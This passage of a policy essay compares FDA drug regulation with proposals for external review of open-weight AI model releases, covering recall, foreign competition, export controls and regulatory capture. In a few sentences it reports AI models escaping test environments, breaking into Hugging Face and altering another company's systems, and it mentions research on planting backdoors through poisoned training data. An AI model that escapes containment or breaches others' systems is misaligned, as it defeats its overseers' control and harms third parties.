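| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 5.1% |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 0.12 | 3.3% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% |

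Suppose companies test 100 effective and 100 ineffective drugs for pancreatic cancer. The usual standard approves about 80 of the effective drugs and two or three of the ineffective ones. The looser standard approves about 99 effective drugs and 28 ineffective ones. Approving about 19 more effective drugs and 25 more ineffective ones is better overall if missing an effective drug does ten times as much harm as approving an ineffective one.

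In the later version by Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), published under the same title, the best threshold is 23.9 to 27.8 per cent for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5 per cent for prostate cancer. FEE cites the 2015 analysis to support its view that the FDA is "far too conservative", but in that analysis the best standard was stricter than the usual one for five of the 25 diseases.

The analysis also treats the drugs that companies submit as fixed, but a looser standard would probably encourage them to submit weaker ones. If only one in ten submitted drugs worked, instead of half, the results for a pancreatic cancer drug would have to be about 0.9 times as likely for a good drug as for a useless one to justify approval, instead of 0.1 times. Loosening the standard might therefore attract drugs that make a stricter one necessary.

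### Pressure to approve

Agencies also face pressure in the other direction, from the companies they regulate. Companies talk to the FDA constantly about their own products, while most patients never contact it. In the 1970s, Senator Edward Kennedy asked the consumer advocate Ralph Nader whether industry and consumer groups put equal pressure on the agency. Nader said industry's was a thousand times greater.

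Since 1992 the FDA has also collected *user fees* from the companies whose drugs it reviews. Congress introduced the fees so the agency could hire more reviewers. In return, the FDA accepted deadlines, now about ten months for an ordinary application and six for a priority one, and reviews became much faster.

The FDA keeps a company's application fee whether or not it approves the drug. But Congress must renew the fees every five years, and the FDA negotiates the terms with industry first. Managers who regularly missed their deadlines would put their staff's funding at risk. The fees therefore put more pressure on the agency to decide quickly than to approve drugs, but a hurried reviewer may miss a danger.

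Some critics think the FDA is still too slow. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control* (2026) points out that the agency approved 46 new drugs in 2025, about as many as ten years earlier, although the number of drugs in testing had risen from around 11,000 before the pandemic to more than 14,000. This is weak evidence of slow reviews, because drugs spend years in trials and most fail.

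Patients can put pressure on the agency too. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* reports that more than 1,000 patients and activists protested outside the FDA's headquarters in 1988 to demand experimental AIDS treatments. They argued, much as in the Bayesian argument, that people who are dying can reasonably accept a greater risk. The FDA now has special programmes for serious diseases. One of them, *accelerated approval*, lets it rely on a *surrogate endpoint*, a measurement such as tumour size that stands in for a benefit the patient would notice.

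### The approval of aducanumab

Biogen, an American drug company, developed aducanumab to clear amyloid plaques, the protein deposits in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Biogen stopped both of its main trials in March 2019 because they seemed unlikely to succeed. Further data then showed that high-dose patients in one trial, EMERGE, had declined about 22 per cent less than those on placebo, but the other trial, ENGAGE, still failed.

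Biogen applied for approval anyway. In November 2020 the FDA consulted its outside advisory committee, and ten of the 11 members voted against the drug and one abstained, according to *Conventional Versus New Treatment*. The agency approved the drug on 7 June 2021 through its accelerated pathway, because it reduced amyloid plaques. *Lessons Learned from Approval of Aducanumab for Alzheimer’s Disease* reports that nobody had asked the committee whether plaques were an acceptable surrogate. The FDA gave Biogen nine years to complete a trial to confirm whether the drug helped patients.

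Three committee members resigned. The FDA's acting commissioner, Janet Woodcock, asked for an independent investigation of contacts between Biogen and agency staff. According to *Aducanumab as a Novel Treatment for Alzheimer’s Disease*, Biogen had priced aducanumab at $56,000 a year per patient. The original label covered everyone with Alzheimer's, including people with more advanced disease than the trials had studied, until the FDA narrowed it a month later. European and Japanese regulators refused the drug that December. Biogen abandoned it in 2024 without completing the confirmatory trial.

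The approval also had defenders, and *A review of public comments* quotes a patient advocacy organisation that called it "well grounded". People with Alzheimer's had few other options, and a slowly fatal disease justifies accepting weaker evidence than hay fever does. But even under the Bayesian analysis, the standard for Alzheimer's would loosen only to about 5 per cent. That gives little support to approving a drug after one of its two main trials had failed, especially a drug that can cause brain swelling.

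### Capture, honest error and reputation

*Capture* occurs when a regulator comes to serve the companies it regulates, or another organised group, at the public's expense. A bad decision alone does not show capture, because a disinterested reviewer can make the same mistake if the evidence is poor.

Evidence of capture would have to show that the interested party changed the decision. One sign is a regulator that treats an influential company more gently than others with similar evidence. Another is a regulator that abandons its usual procedure to reach the answer the company wants. The aducanumab case partly fits the second sign, since the FDA switched to a surrogate endpoint that its committee had not considered. But officials who sincerely believed that removing plaques would help patients might have done the same, so the case is good evidence of a poor decision but weaker evidence of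 capture.

Daniel Carpenter, the Harvard political scientist who co-wrote *An FDA for AI?*, argues in *Reputation and Power* (2010) that concern for their reputation keeps agencies from giving in to industry more often. Doctors trust the FDA's approvals, and judges and politicians usually defer to its experts, because they think it is competent and protects patients. An agency that regularly gave in to companies would lose this trust and the authority that depends on it, so its officials have a selfish reason to resist. *Drug Kingpin*, a review of the book in *Issues in Science and Technology*, praises its history but finds it less useful for understanding why regulators act as they do.

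Concern for reputation cannot prevent every bad approval, partly because different groups admire an agency for different things. The FDA lost the respect of many scientists when it approved aducanumab, but some patients praised it. Concern for reputation can also make an agency reluctant to admit a mistake, which may be one reason the FDA was slow to act on rofecoxib. One proposed remedy was a separate national centre to monitor drugs after approval, so that officials would not have to judge their own approvals.

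### The case against an AI regulator

A new AI regulator would have no reputation to protect and would need to hire people who understand the most advanced models. The developers employ many of those people and can pay them more. The Washington Examiner piece quotes two scholars who argue that regulators unfamiliar with a technology become fearful and demand unnecessary tests to protect themselves in case something goes wrong. Such regulators could also be too easily impressed by a developer's explanation and approve a dangerous model.

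A regulator can rely on the developer's knowledge, as the FDA relies on data from drug sponsors, and mandatory fees could pay for good salaries for its staff. These measures would not solve the whole problem, however, because even the best experts lack reliable tests for some dangers.

Delay is a more serious objection for AI than for most drugs. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* points out that a typical drug takes 10–15 years to develop, while an AI model often lasts only 10–15 months. The comparison is unfair because most of a drug's development time goes into research and trials, not the FDA's review. But even a ten-month review would use up most of a model's useful life. The essay also argues that delaying a general-purpose model could hold back the whole economy.

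People would still have the previous models during a review, so they would lose only the new model's improvements. If a model is useful for a year, a 30-day review takes up about 8 per cent of that time. A developer of open weights could also offer the model on its own servers during the review. The damage from delay therefore depends largely on how the review is designed, especially its deadline and what happens if the agency misses it. Automatic approval would repeat the weakness of the 1938 drug law, and an indefinite wait would repeat that of the 1962 law. Congress could make approval automatic after the deadline only if the developer had submitted all the required tests, so that the agency could not block a complete application by failing to act.

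Regulation can also protect large companies from smaller competitors. One drug company submitted 27 pages to the FDA for a new product in 1938, 12,370 pages for another in 1962 and about 72,000 for a third in 1968. By 1976 a new drug cost an estimated $24 million to develop, 10 to 20 times as much as in the early 1960s, according to a Cato Institute article. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* warns that start-ups, universities and open-source developers could not afford a similar process for AI.

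A regulator could avoid much of this problem by reviewing only the most capable models. If a review costs a developer $5 million, it adds 1 per cent to the cost of a $500 million model but 50 per cent to the cost of a $10 million one. A company that can pay for the $500 million model can usually pay for the review, and the rules could exempt the cheaper model unless it had unusually dangerous abilities. A developer that gives away a powerful model would still have no sales to cover the cost of review, so the government could waive its fee but still require the evidence.

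Political misuse is harder to prevent through a regulator's design. A president who dislikes an AI company could ask the regulator to find a problem with its next model. The Washington Examiner piece repeats complaints that the FDA under Marty Makary reversed its earlier guidance and then arbitrarily rejected drugs for melanoma and Huntington's disease. Those complaints come from opponents of the decisions, but they show that even a long-established agency can be accused of acting arbitrarily.

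Political interference can also happen without a licensing law, as it did when the Commerce Department shut down Fable 5. A law could require the regulator to publish its standards, give written reasons and defend them in court, which would at least make a political refusal harder to hide. In *Daniel Carpenter on Smart Regulation*, an interview on Conversations with Tyler, Carpenter favours fewer political appointees below the head of an agency, which would make it harder for a president to control individual decisions.

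These safeguards would work less well for AI than for drugs. A court might take a year to overturn an unjustified refusal, and the model could be obsolete by then. The company might also prefer to please the president rather than sue. Opponents of licensing also argue that requiring permission to release a tool that produces speech would violate the First Amendment. Better procedures might help the government defend a licensing law, but the law would still fail if the courts ruled the requirement itself unconstitutional.

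## Whether a refusal can be enforced against open weights

Whoever decides to publish a model's weights gets no later chance to correct a mistake, because anyone who has downloaded the model can keep using it and make more copies. By contrast, when Merck withdrew rofecoxib, pharmacies stopped selling it and patients' remaining pills soon ran out.

### Ten years with and without a recall

Suppose a product brings society benefits worth 4 a year for ten years. There is a 10 per cent chance that it also does harm worth 50 a year, and nobody can tell whether it does until people have used it for a year.

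If a regulator can then withdraw the product, a harmless one yields 40 over the decade and a harmful one yields −46 in its only year of use. The average is 0.9 × 40 − 0.1 × 46, or about +31. If nobody can withdraw it, the harm continues for all ten years, and the average is 40 − 0.1 × 500, or −10.

Now suppose a year-long test would reveal the harm before release. Society loses the first year's benefit but avoids the harm, so the average is 0.9 × 36, or about +32, before subtracting the cost of the test.

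| | Can be withdrawn | Cannot be withdrawn |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | +31.4 | −10 |
| Test for a year, then decide | +32.4 | +32.4 |
| Most that the test is worth paying for | 1 | 32.4 |
| Chance of harm above which a free test is worth the wait | 8% | 0.9% |

The last column also shows that recall affects who should decide, because self-assessment is much less dangerous when somebody can reverse the decision. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a selfish developer keeps 20 per cent of the benefit and bears 2 per cent of the harm. It expects to gain 7 by releasing an irrevocable product immediately and about 6.5 by waiting for the test, so it releases. Society loses 10 when it could have gained 32 by waiting. The developer would also release a revocable product immediately, but that would leave society only 1 worse off than waiting.

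These figures are based on the assumptions that benefits and harms stay the same each year, that the test never errs, and that waiting loses only a year's benefit. The assumption that harm shows after one year makes withdrawal look unusually effective. Rofecoxib was on sale for more than five years before it was withdrawn. If the harm took five years to show, releasing the revocable product would be worth only about +13. Ten years is also a long life for an AI model, but the order of the results is the same over two years.

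Waiting for a test is not worth it if harm is very unlikely or if the test costs more than it saves. Waiting is also worth less if the test is poor. For an irrevocable product, waiting would be worth about +12 if the test missed half of the harmful products. If it missed more than 78 per cent of them, society would do better never to release the product.

dri.es' *Responsibility follows control* accepts that irreversibility is the strongest argument for restricting an open release, but would require extraordinary evidence before anyone blocked one. That standard would protect developers from refusals based on vague fears. In the example, however, it would also let through a product with a 10 per cent chance of serious harm, because nobody would have extraordinary evidence of the danger until after release.

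### Comparable models from abroad

The example has only one developer. If an American regulator refuses a model and a Chinese company publishes an equally capable one, anyone who wants the dangerous ability can download the Chinese model.

Estimates of how soon this would happen range from about four to eight months. The shortest is Epoch AI's four-month average, about the difference in general ability between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI estimated about three months in October 2025, so the gap has not clearly narrowed. Its October 2026 estimate for cybersecurity was six to seven months. The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro roughly eight months behind the frontier in May. In July, CAISI judged Z.ai's GLM-5.2 comparable to an American model about six months older.

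These estimates compare open models with the best closed ones, so they give the lead of a company considering publishing weights as capable as the best closed model. A company whose model only matches Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July, has no lead over open models.

American firms already use open models widely. The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* cites a survey by the start-up investor Y Combinator, in which nearly half of the founders who responded used open-weight models in their products. The survey was not limited to Chinese models, and Y Combinator was using it to argue against a ban. According to The National Law Review, in mid-2026 Chinese models handled about 61 per cent of the text passing through OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many models. OpenRouter's customers can switch models easily and probably care more about price than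 most firms do, so this figure may overstate the Chinese share of the wider market.

Foreign developers can also take advantage of an American refusal. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 the day after the Commerce Department's order against Fable 5, and Lawfare treats the release as a response to the order. Z.ai must have trained the model well before then, but the order gave the company a good opportunity to advertise a model that the US government could not shut down.

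Suppose a regulator permanently refuses the irrevocable product in the example, and a foreign developer later publishes one with the same benefits and dangers. The refusal has then only delayed those benefits and dangers. Each year of delay prevents an expected harm of 5 and forgoes a benefit of 4, for a net gain of 1. If tests have already shown that the product is harmful, the net gain is 46 a year.

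| When the foreign product appears | Gain from refusal, 10% chance of harm | Gain from refusal, harm established |
|---|---|---|
| Already available | 0 | 0 |
| After 4 months | 0.3 | 15 |
| After 7 months | 0.6 | 27 |
| Not within ten years | 10 | 460 |

With a four-month lead, refusing the doubtful product achieves almost nothing, but refusing the one known to be harmful is still worth nearly four years of its benefits. A year-long test also makes little sense, since the foreign product would arrive before the test ended.

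The table leaves out what people could do with the delay. If software companies used the four months to fix enough flaws to reduce the harm by a fifth for the rest of the decade, the fixes would be worth almost 10 even for the doubtful product, about 30 times as much as the delay itself. The benefit would be much smaller for a model that helps people make biological weapons, because four months is too short to develop and distribute a vaccine.

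### How dependable the foreign supply is

Foreign developers depend partly on American technology. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, a White House technology adviser, accused Moonshot of *distillation*, which means copying a rival model's abilities by sending it large numbers of queries. Kratsios also said Moonshot had used export-controlled Nvidia servers in Thailand. If he is right, the United States could slow some foreign releases by protecting its models and chips. But distillation works on closed models too, so refusing to let an American company publish its weights would not prevent it.

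The Chinese government may also restrict the supply of open weights. In July, Reuters reported that officials had discussed limiting overseas access to the best Chinese models, or even barring their public release (CNAS, 2026). ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that, under a draft rule of 16 October, companies would need an export licence for the weights of a model that took at least 10²⁶ calculations to train, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks among the world's ten best on any of several measures. No Chinese model released by 20 October had reached the training threshold, but four had passed the parameter threshold.

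The draft does not cover weights that are already public, which gives Chinese companies a reason to publish their next models before the rule takes effect. The Indian Express' *China’s AI export order is a switch, not a wall* adds that open-weight models already in use worldwide would get automatic licences. China could therefore stop future releases but might not. An American regulator could not count on Chinese restraint, and an American developer could not assume that a Chinese company would publish whatever it withheld.

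### Hosting sites, cloud providers and business users

MacCarthy argues that safety reviews will be ineffective unless the government can ban the models that fail them. The usual objection is that once the weights are public, a ban would stop only law-abiding Americans. MacCarthy answers that people mostly get open models from a platform such as Hugging Face, or run them on computers rented from companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. American law applies to all of these companies. In his view, a ban would drive a dangerous model underground, and ordinary businesses would avoid it as they do stolen credit cards.

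A hosting site can delete a model's files and modified versions of the model. This would make the model harder to find, especially for people with little technical skill. It would not affect copies on private computers, and sites in other countries could keep offering the files.

Cloud providers are a stronger point of control for the largest models. A model with 2 trillion parameters takes up a terabyte even when compressed to four bits per parameter, so running it normally requires about 13 data-centre processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Few criminals own such equipment. A provider can easily stop offering a banned model as a service, but it may not notice if a customer rents the processors and loads the weights itself. Foreign providers could also rent out the equipment, and smaller models don't need it. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models able to run on consumer hardware matched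 the best models from a year or less earlier. Control over the cloud may therefore restrict access to a given level of ability for only about a year.

Business users would mostly obey a ban, because they answer to customers and auditors and have money to lose. But few of them want to make a weapon, so a ban on business use would do more to prevent accidents, such as an AI agent breaking into another company's systems while carrying out an ordinary task. Open models pose this danger too. MacCarthy mentions that researchers found Kimi K3 had escaped its test environment, although it did not break into anyone else's site.

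Whether such a leaky ban is worthwhile depends on how strong the evidence against the model is. Suppose the ban ends 90 per cent of the legitimate use of the product in the example, so society loses 3.6 a year. If tests have established the harm of 50 a year, the ban is worthwhile if it prevents more than 7 per cent of that harm. If there is only a 10 per cent chance that the product is harmful, the ban must prevent 72 per cent of the harm. MacCarthy's argument is therefore strong for the models he wants to ban, which have failed a reliable test, but weak for models that officials are only worried about.

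Some legitimate users would also lose an important defence. The Atlantic Council points out that after OpenAI's model broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model to investigate because the safeguards on closed models had blocked the work.

MacCarthy concedes that American law cannot easily control offshore computers, foreign AI companies or their foreign customers. He proposes cooperation with China on a few narrow dangers, and thinks the United States would have more leverage if every model had to meet American safety rules to enter the market. He criticises the government for giving up this leverage by excluding open models from its voluntary review. Market access should matter to a company that sells a service to Americans, but it provides much less leverage over a developer that gives away its weights and earns little from American users.

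### Export controls and chips

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still reduce these risks, but only if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. Hosted access is one, as the order against Fable 5 showed. According to Tech Policy Press, open weights have escaped export licensing because nobody can contain their spread after publication.

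The legal tools also work better against services than against downloaded files. Interconnected relays the view that downloading an open model might count as an exempt transfer of information. A contract with Moonshot to run Kimi K3 for an American company would be easier to block because it is clearly a transaction. Officials have considered putting Chinese developers on the Entity List, which restricts what American companies may export to them. A listing would not by itself stop Americans from downloading the developers' models, and the government has been reluctant to use it. Malay Mail (2026) reported in June that the government had held off listing DeepSeek to avoid worsening relations with China. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found that by mid-October the government had still not listed any Chinese open-weight developer over distillation.

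Restricting access to chips is one way to slow the development of the next model. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much AI computing power as China, and Chinese companies have made up some of the difference by renting chips abroad. A rule issued on 16 November requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre that will give Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power, which The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

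This limit would seriously hinder training a large model. The largest Chinese models took about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations, according to ChinaTalk. If each chip manages 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, 750 chips would need about two years to do that many. But the rule does not affect chips already in China or weights already published, and fine-tuning a published model takes far fewer than 750 chips. Export controls also do little about misuse by people inside the United States, as Just Security observes.

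### When refusal is worth it

A regulator has reason to refuse a doubtful release because open weights can't be recalled, but the refusal achieves less if similar models are available from abroad. Which consideration matters more depends mainly on how far the model is ahead of the best open model in the dangerous ability. This lead may differ from its lead in general ability.

Irreversibility matters more for a model that is clearly ahead in hacking or biology, especially if tests have shown it is dangerous or defenders can use the delay. The possibility that a foreign company will catch up in six months does not justify giving attackers the model today. A refusal to allow the release of such a model is also the easiest to enforce, because the weights are still on the developer's own machines and the regulator has to deal with only one company.

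Foreign supply matters more when a model is no more dangerous than those already available, because refusing it would prevent little harm. Even if all these models are too dangerous, refusing one more American release will not remove the others. Governments would have to act against existing copies through hosting sites and cloud providers, and other countries would have to do the same.

A model with a lead of only a few months is harder to judge. A short review could still find a serious danger in time for a refusal to help, but a review as long as the lead would leave little of the protection it was meant to provide.

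## Proposals for external review of open-weight releases

No American law requires a company to get outside approval before it publishes a model's weights. Four proposals would have an outsider examine at least some models first, but they differ on who should do it and whether a bad result should stop the release. They follow a 2023 suggestion by the Ada Lovelace Institute that governments adapt the FDA's approval gates to AI, so that a developer would have to satisfy a regulator before moving to the next stage.

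The first question about each scheme is which models it covers, because a reviewer cannot act on a model it never sees. The schemes also differ in who reviews the models, who pays, what evidence the developer must supply, whether anyone assesses the benefits, and what happens after a bad result.

### Openness in proportion to demonstrated safety

*Beyond the Binary*, by Özcan and colleagues, proposes a tiered scheme for advanced open-weight models, in which a developer could open a model further as the developer produces better evidence of safety. The scheme would allow an open release only if there is credible evidence that the developer can effectively reduce the risks. The burden of proof would be on the developer, so a model with inconclusive test results would stay in a restricted tier.

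AI safety institutes, such as Britain's, would set the risk thresholds and document how to test against them, and governments would enforce the rules. One method the proposal recommends is the *safety case*, a structured argument that links precise claims about a model to the evidence for them. A developer might claim that an amateur could not use its model to make a nerve agent, even after retraining it. The developer would support this claim with results from worst-case fine-tuning and explain why those tests would have found the ability if the model had it.

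Thinking Machines' plan for staged access is similar, except that the company decides for itself when to move to the next stage.

The tiered scheme depends heavily on the institutes, which have different priorities. Singapore's, for example, seems more interested in particular applications than in the most advanced models. People everywhere can download a model that a developer publishes in one country, so the most lenient institute could set the standard for all the institutes. For this reason, Özcan and colleagues want the institutes to cooperate. They would prefer formal global standards but think the bodies that write them work too slowly for AI.

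The scheme is meant to preserve the benefits of open models, but a developer qualifies for a more open tier by showing that its model is safe, whether or not the model is useful. A model that helps hospitals would get the same treatment as one that writes jokes if both posed the same risk.

### Antitrust protection in exchange for open weights

Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer want American companies to publish more open models. In the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, they report that Chinese models made up 41 per cent of open-weight downloads from Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, compared with 36.5 per cent for American ones. They think developers choose Chinese models partly because American releases are too irregular to plan around.

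American AI companies want protection from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, so that they can cooperate against theft and distillation of their models. Some also want to agree to slow AI development, but Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that existing legal protections would only partly cover such an agreement.

The Manhattan Institute proposes that any company claiming the new protection must, in return, publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once the models pass independent risk evaluations. The memo's summary leaves open who would carry out the evaluations and who would pay for them.

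The trade could give companies an incentive to make their models look dangerous. Suppose the protection is worth 10 to a company, but publishing a strong open model would cost it 15 in lost sales. If the model passes, the company ends up 5 worse off. If the model fails and the company keeps the protection anyway, it gains 10. The trade would then attract only companies that expect a more than one-in-three chance of failing. Evaluators would have to watch for developers that exaggerate dangers as well as the usual ones that hide them. Congress could fix this by withholding the protection until the company has published a model that passes.

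A fixed schedule would also pressure the evaluators, much as deadlines do at the FDA, because every failure would delay a release promised to the public.

The Manhattan Institute admits that few models would qualify. A suitable model must be good enough to compete with Chinese ones, safe enough to publish, and unlikely to give away a company's valuable secrets. The paper *Position* (2025) instead proposes requiring the leading developers to release much smaller versions of their models after a set delay. Smaller versions are easier to release safely but less likely to win users back from Chinese models.

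The memo also argues, reasonably, that the burden of proof should not fall on users, who can't easily check a model for a hidden "backdoor." Research by Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute found that as few as 250 poisoned training documents can plant one. The memo presents no public evidence that China has planted a backdoor in any model, but its argument doesn't depend on that and would apply to American models too.

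### Government examiners for the largest developers

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, wants the government to be the final judge. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* covers any developer that has started training a model with at least 10²⁶ calculations and has spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. It has no separate rules for open weights, so a developer above both thresholds would have the same duties whether or not it published its models' weights.

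Each of these developers would publish a safety framework covering weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. Government examiners would check whether the developer follows its framework and whether the framework meets federal minimum standards. A developer could therefore no longer pass by obeying weak rules it wrote for itself. The examiners would include a permanent oversight team, modelled on the one the Federal Reserve uses for the largest banks.

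ARI would let private verifiers help once enough competent ones exist. At first the developer would choose a verifier to work alongside the government. Later, two verifiers would do most of the checking in each area of risk, one chosen by the developer and one by the government. Developers would pay them through a fund run by the regulator. ARI would also cap the share of a verifier's revenue that could come from one developer, and make verifiers rotate. These rules deal with most of the problems of evaluators who depend on the company they evaluate. Only the government could impose penalties or decide whether a framework is adequate.

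In an emergency, senior officials could halt a release immediately. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. Drug law also uses the phrase "substantial evidence" but puts the burden of proof on the company. ARI's rules are more cautious before an emergency arises. If the developer and the government disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate, the developer should delay the release until they settle the dispute.

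That waiting rule is the most valuable part of the plan for open weights, because the recall power ARI also proposes would not affect copies already downloaded.

The federal standards could change, but they could never expose the public to more risk than the previous ones did. This limit would stop the gradual rise in risk that comparisons with existing models allow. It could also prevent the release of an American model after a foreign company had published one that was just as dangerous.

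### Mandatory testing without a veto

OpenAI published its own plan, *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI*, in early June 2026, the same week that President Trump signed his order on voluntary reviews. The plan would make CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, the government's main institution for the safety of advanced AI. According to an article reposted on longform.social, CAISI would have to evaluate "the most capable frontier models" before their public release. That requirement does not distinguish between open and closed models.

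CAISI could not stop a release, and Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. If CAISI could test only one model a month and had a month to finish each review, two of three models submitted at once could be released untested. American drug law had a similar weakness from 1938 to 1962, but the FDA could refuse a drug if it acted in time.

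Khan, who works at the Institute for Security and Technology, also thinks the plan relies on tests that nobody has developed. The plan doesn't define "severe risk", although several of its rules depend on the term. CAISI would work out some of the missing methods with the companies it would test. The plan would also replace state safety laws, and Khan worries that Congress might abolish them before the federal system is ready.

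Other parts of the plan would put some pressure on developers. They would have to publish reports on their tests and hire an independent auditor each year, and they could be liable for severe harm. But Khan notes that the auditor would check only whether a company followed the rules, including its own framework, and that the company could remove confidential details from its reports. Liability is a weak deterrent for open-weight releases because it is hard to link the weights to an attack.

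Mandatory testing would improve on the present system because evaluators would no longer need the developer's permission. CAISI could also warn hospitals or software companies about a dangerous ability before the weights were public. OpenAI later went further than testing and called for "shared safety bars" to determine when development should slow down or stop.

Khan reports that Anthropic proposed a system like the one the Federal Aviation Administration runs for aircraft, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests. AI Central's *Cui Bono* adds that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants mandatory tests for sufficiently capable models whether or not their developers publish the weights.

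### The proposals side by side

| Question | Tiered release | Antitrust trade | ARI's examiners | CAISI testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which models? | Advanced open-weight models | Models from companies that claim the protection | Models from developers above both size thresholds | "The most capable frontier models" |
| Are open weights covered? | Yes, explicitly | Yes, explicitly | Yes, if the developer is large enough | The main requirement makes no distinction |
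| Who reviews? | Safety institutes set thresholds and governments enforce them | Independent evaluators | The government, later with private verifiers | CAISI, with a yearly private audit |
| Who pays? | No payer named in the summary | No payer named in the summary | The government at first; developers pay private verifiers through a public fund | Unsettled for the tests; developers hire the auditors |
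| What evidence? | Credible evidence that the developer can reduce the risks | A passed risk evaluation | An adequate safety framework, with tests and inspections | A government evaluation and the developer's own reports |
| Do benefits count? | As a reason for openness, but not as a test | The model must be "capable" | No | Not in the evaluation |
| What does a bad result do? | Keeps the model in a restricted tier | Keeps the model closed | Can lead to penalties or a halt | Leaves the decision to the developer |

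None of these schemes would require a developer to show that its model does any good, as a drug company must for its drugs. The antitrust trade comes closest, because a company could not meet its obligation by publishing a useless model.

The federal government's existing review is voluntary and reportedly excludes open models, though The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported in August that officials might add them later. In Tech Policy Press, MacCarthy illustrates what the exclusion could mean with Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1, which got onto the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, so the review would not cover it.

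### A standing review body for AI

The ITPRB, the federal review panel for pathogen research, is another possible template. An AI version could review any open release that might add a serious danger. Developers would declare whether their models were more capable than existing open models in biology or hacking, and the panel would audit some of the developers that said no. This would catch a dangerous model from a small company, which ARI's thresholds would miss.

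None of the four proposals would create such a panel for AI, although someone else may have suggested one. ARI's permanent team is the nearest equivalent, but it would examine only large developers. Some members of Congress have wanted to go further than an advisory panel. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* describes and opposes bipartisan proposals to allow open release only for models licensed as low-risk.

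The ITPRB has influence because researchers want federal grants. An AI company can publish a model without one, so Congress would have to give an AI panel another way to influence developers. It could forbid publication until the panel had reported, or stop federal agencies from buying from companies that skipped the review.

An AI panel would have an advantage over its counterpart in biology, because closed models show what open ones will soon be able to do. For this reason, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, recommended government or independent audits of certain closed models in 2024. If open models are four to seven months behind, a panel that had already studied the best closed models could have its tests ready by the time an open model caught up. It might then be able to review a release in days rather than the 90 days the ITPRB has.

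### The case against restricting open releases

Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and other companies published an open letter on 24 July 2026 against "premature restrictions" on open weights. According to AI Central, 25 companies signed at first, and more than 270 had signed within two weeks. Nvidia's copy of the letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, acknowledges that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", including altered versions that are hard to trace. But it argues against a ban because defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use.

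IT-Online's *Tech leaders clash over open source AI* (2026) reprints much of the letter, including its claim that a hospital or factory could use a cheap specialised model for routine work and pay for the most advanced ones only when it needed them. According to the letter, these organisations could also keep control of their data and avoid depending on one supplier.

These benefits are real, but they are reasons not to ban open models, and none of the four proposals would ban them. The argument about defenders is also stronger for hacking than for biology, where defences take far longer to prepare. OpenAI joined the letter within days, less than two months after calling for mandatory testing.

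Both sides have money at stake. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* quotes Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, who thinks many companies' safety concerns are genuine but notes that OpenAI and Anthropic are vulnerable to cheaper rivals. On the other side, Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and Microsoft rents out computers to run them. These interests justify examining each proposal's details, but they don't show that either side is wrong.

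The Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade group for software companies, wants the law to deal with how people use a model. In *Supporting Choice in the AI Model Ecosystem* (2026), published in August, it asks governments to "tie responsibility to conduct, not release", give guidance on checking where a model came from, and invest in shared testing tools. In December, the group again urged lawmakers to preserve access to open models, as Dille (2026) reported in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*. It argued that industries of all kinds benefit from lower costs.

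Holding users liable for their conduct works well when a hospital installs a model carelessly, because patients know whom to sue, but a terrorist who downloads the same model may be impossible to find and could never pay for the damage. An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner goes further, opposing both a requirement for federal permission to publish and indefinite liability for what strangers build. If the government accepted both demands, the developer's own judgement would be almost the only protection before release.

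The best objection to reviewing models for biological risk is that a lack of knowledge may not be what stops most attackers. The Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* points out that making a biological weapon also takes practical skill, a laboratory, materials and equipment. Companies that make DNA to order can screen their customers' orders. If these obstacles are strong, a model that answers biology questions slightly better adds little danger. But a model can help people get past some of them, for example by explaining why an experiment failed.

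In *AI #179 Part 2*, Zvi Mowshowitz thinks some opponents of regulation want the law both to guarantee that anyone may always publish any open model and to prevent catastrophes. He is right that no law can do both, though a law could still leave nearly all open models unrestricted.

The Open-Source AI Leadership Act, which a House subcommittee approved on 1 September 2026, would have the government promote American open models. As the sponsor's office explains in *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (2026), the Commerce Department would look for and try to remove whatever discourages people from using these models. It would also assess models from countries such as China for censorship, weak security and help with biological weapons, and publish its findings. Unless Congress passes the bill before the new session begins in January, its supporters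 will have to reintroduce it.

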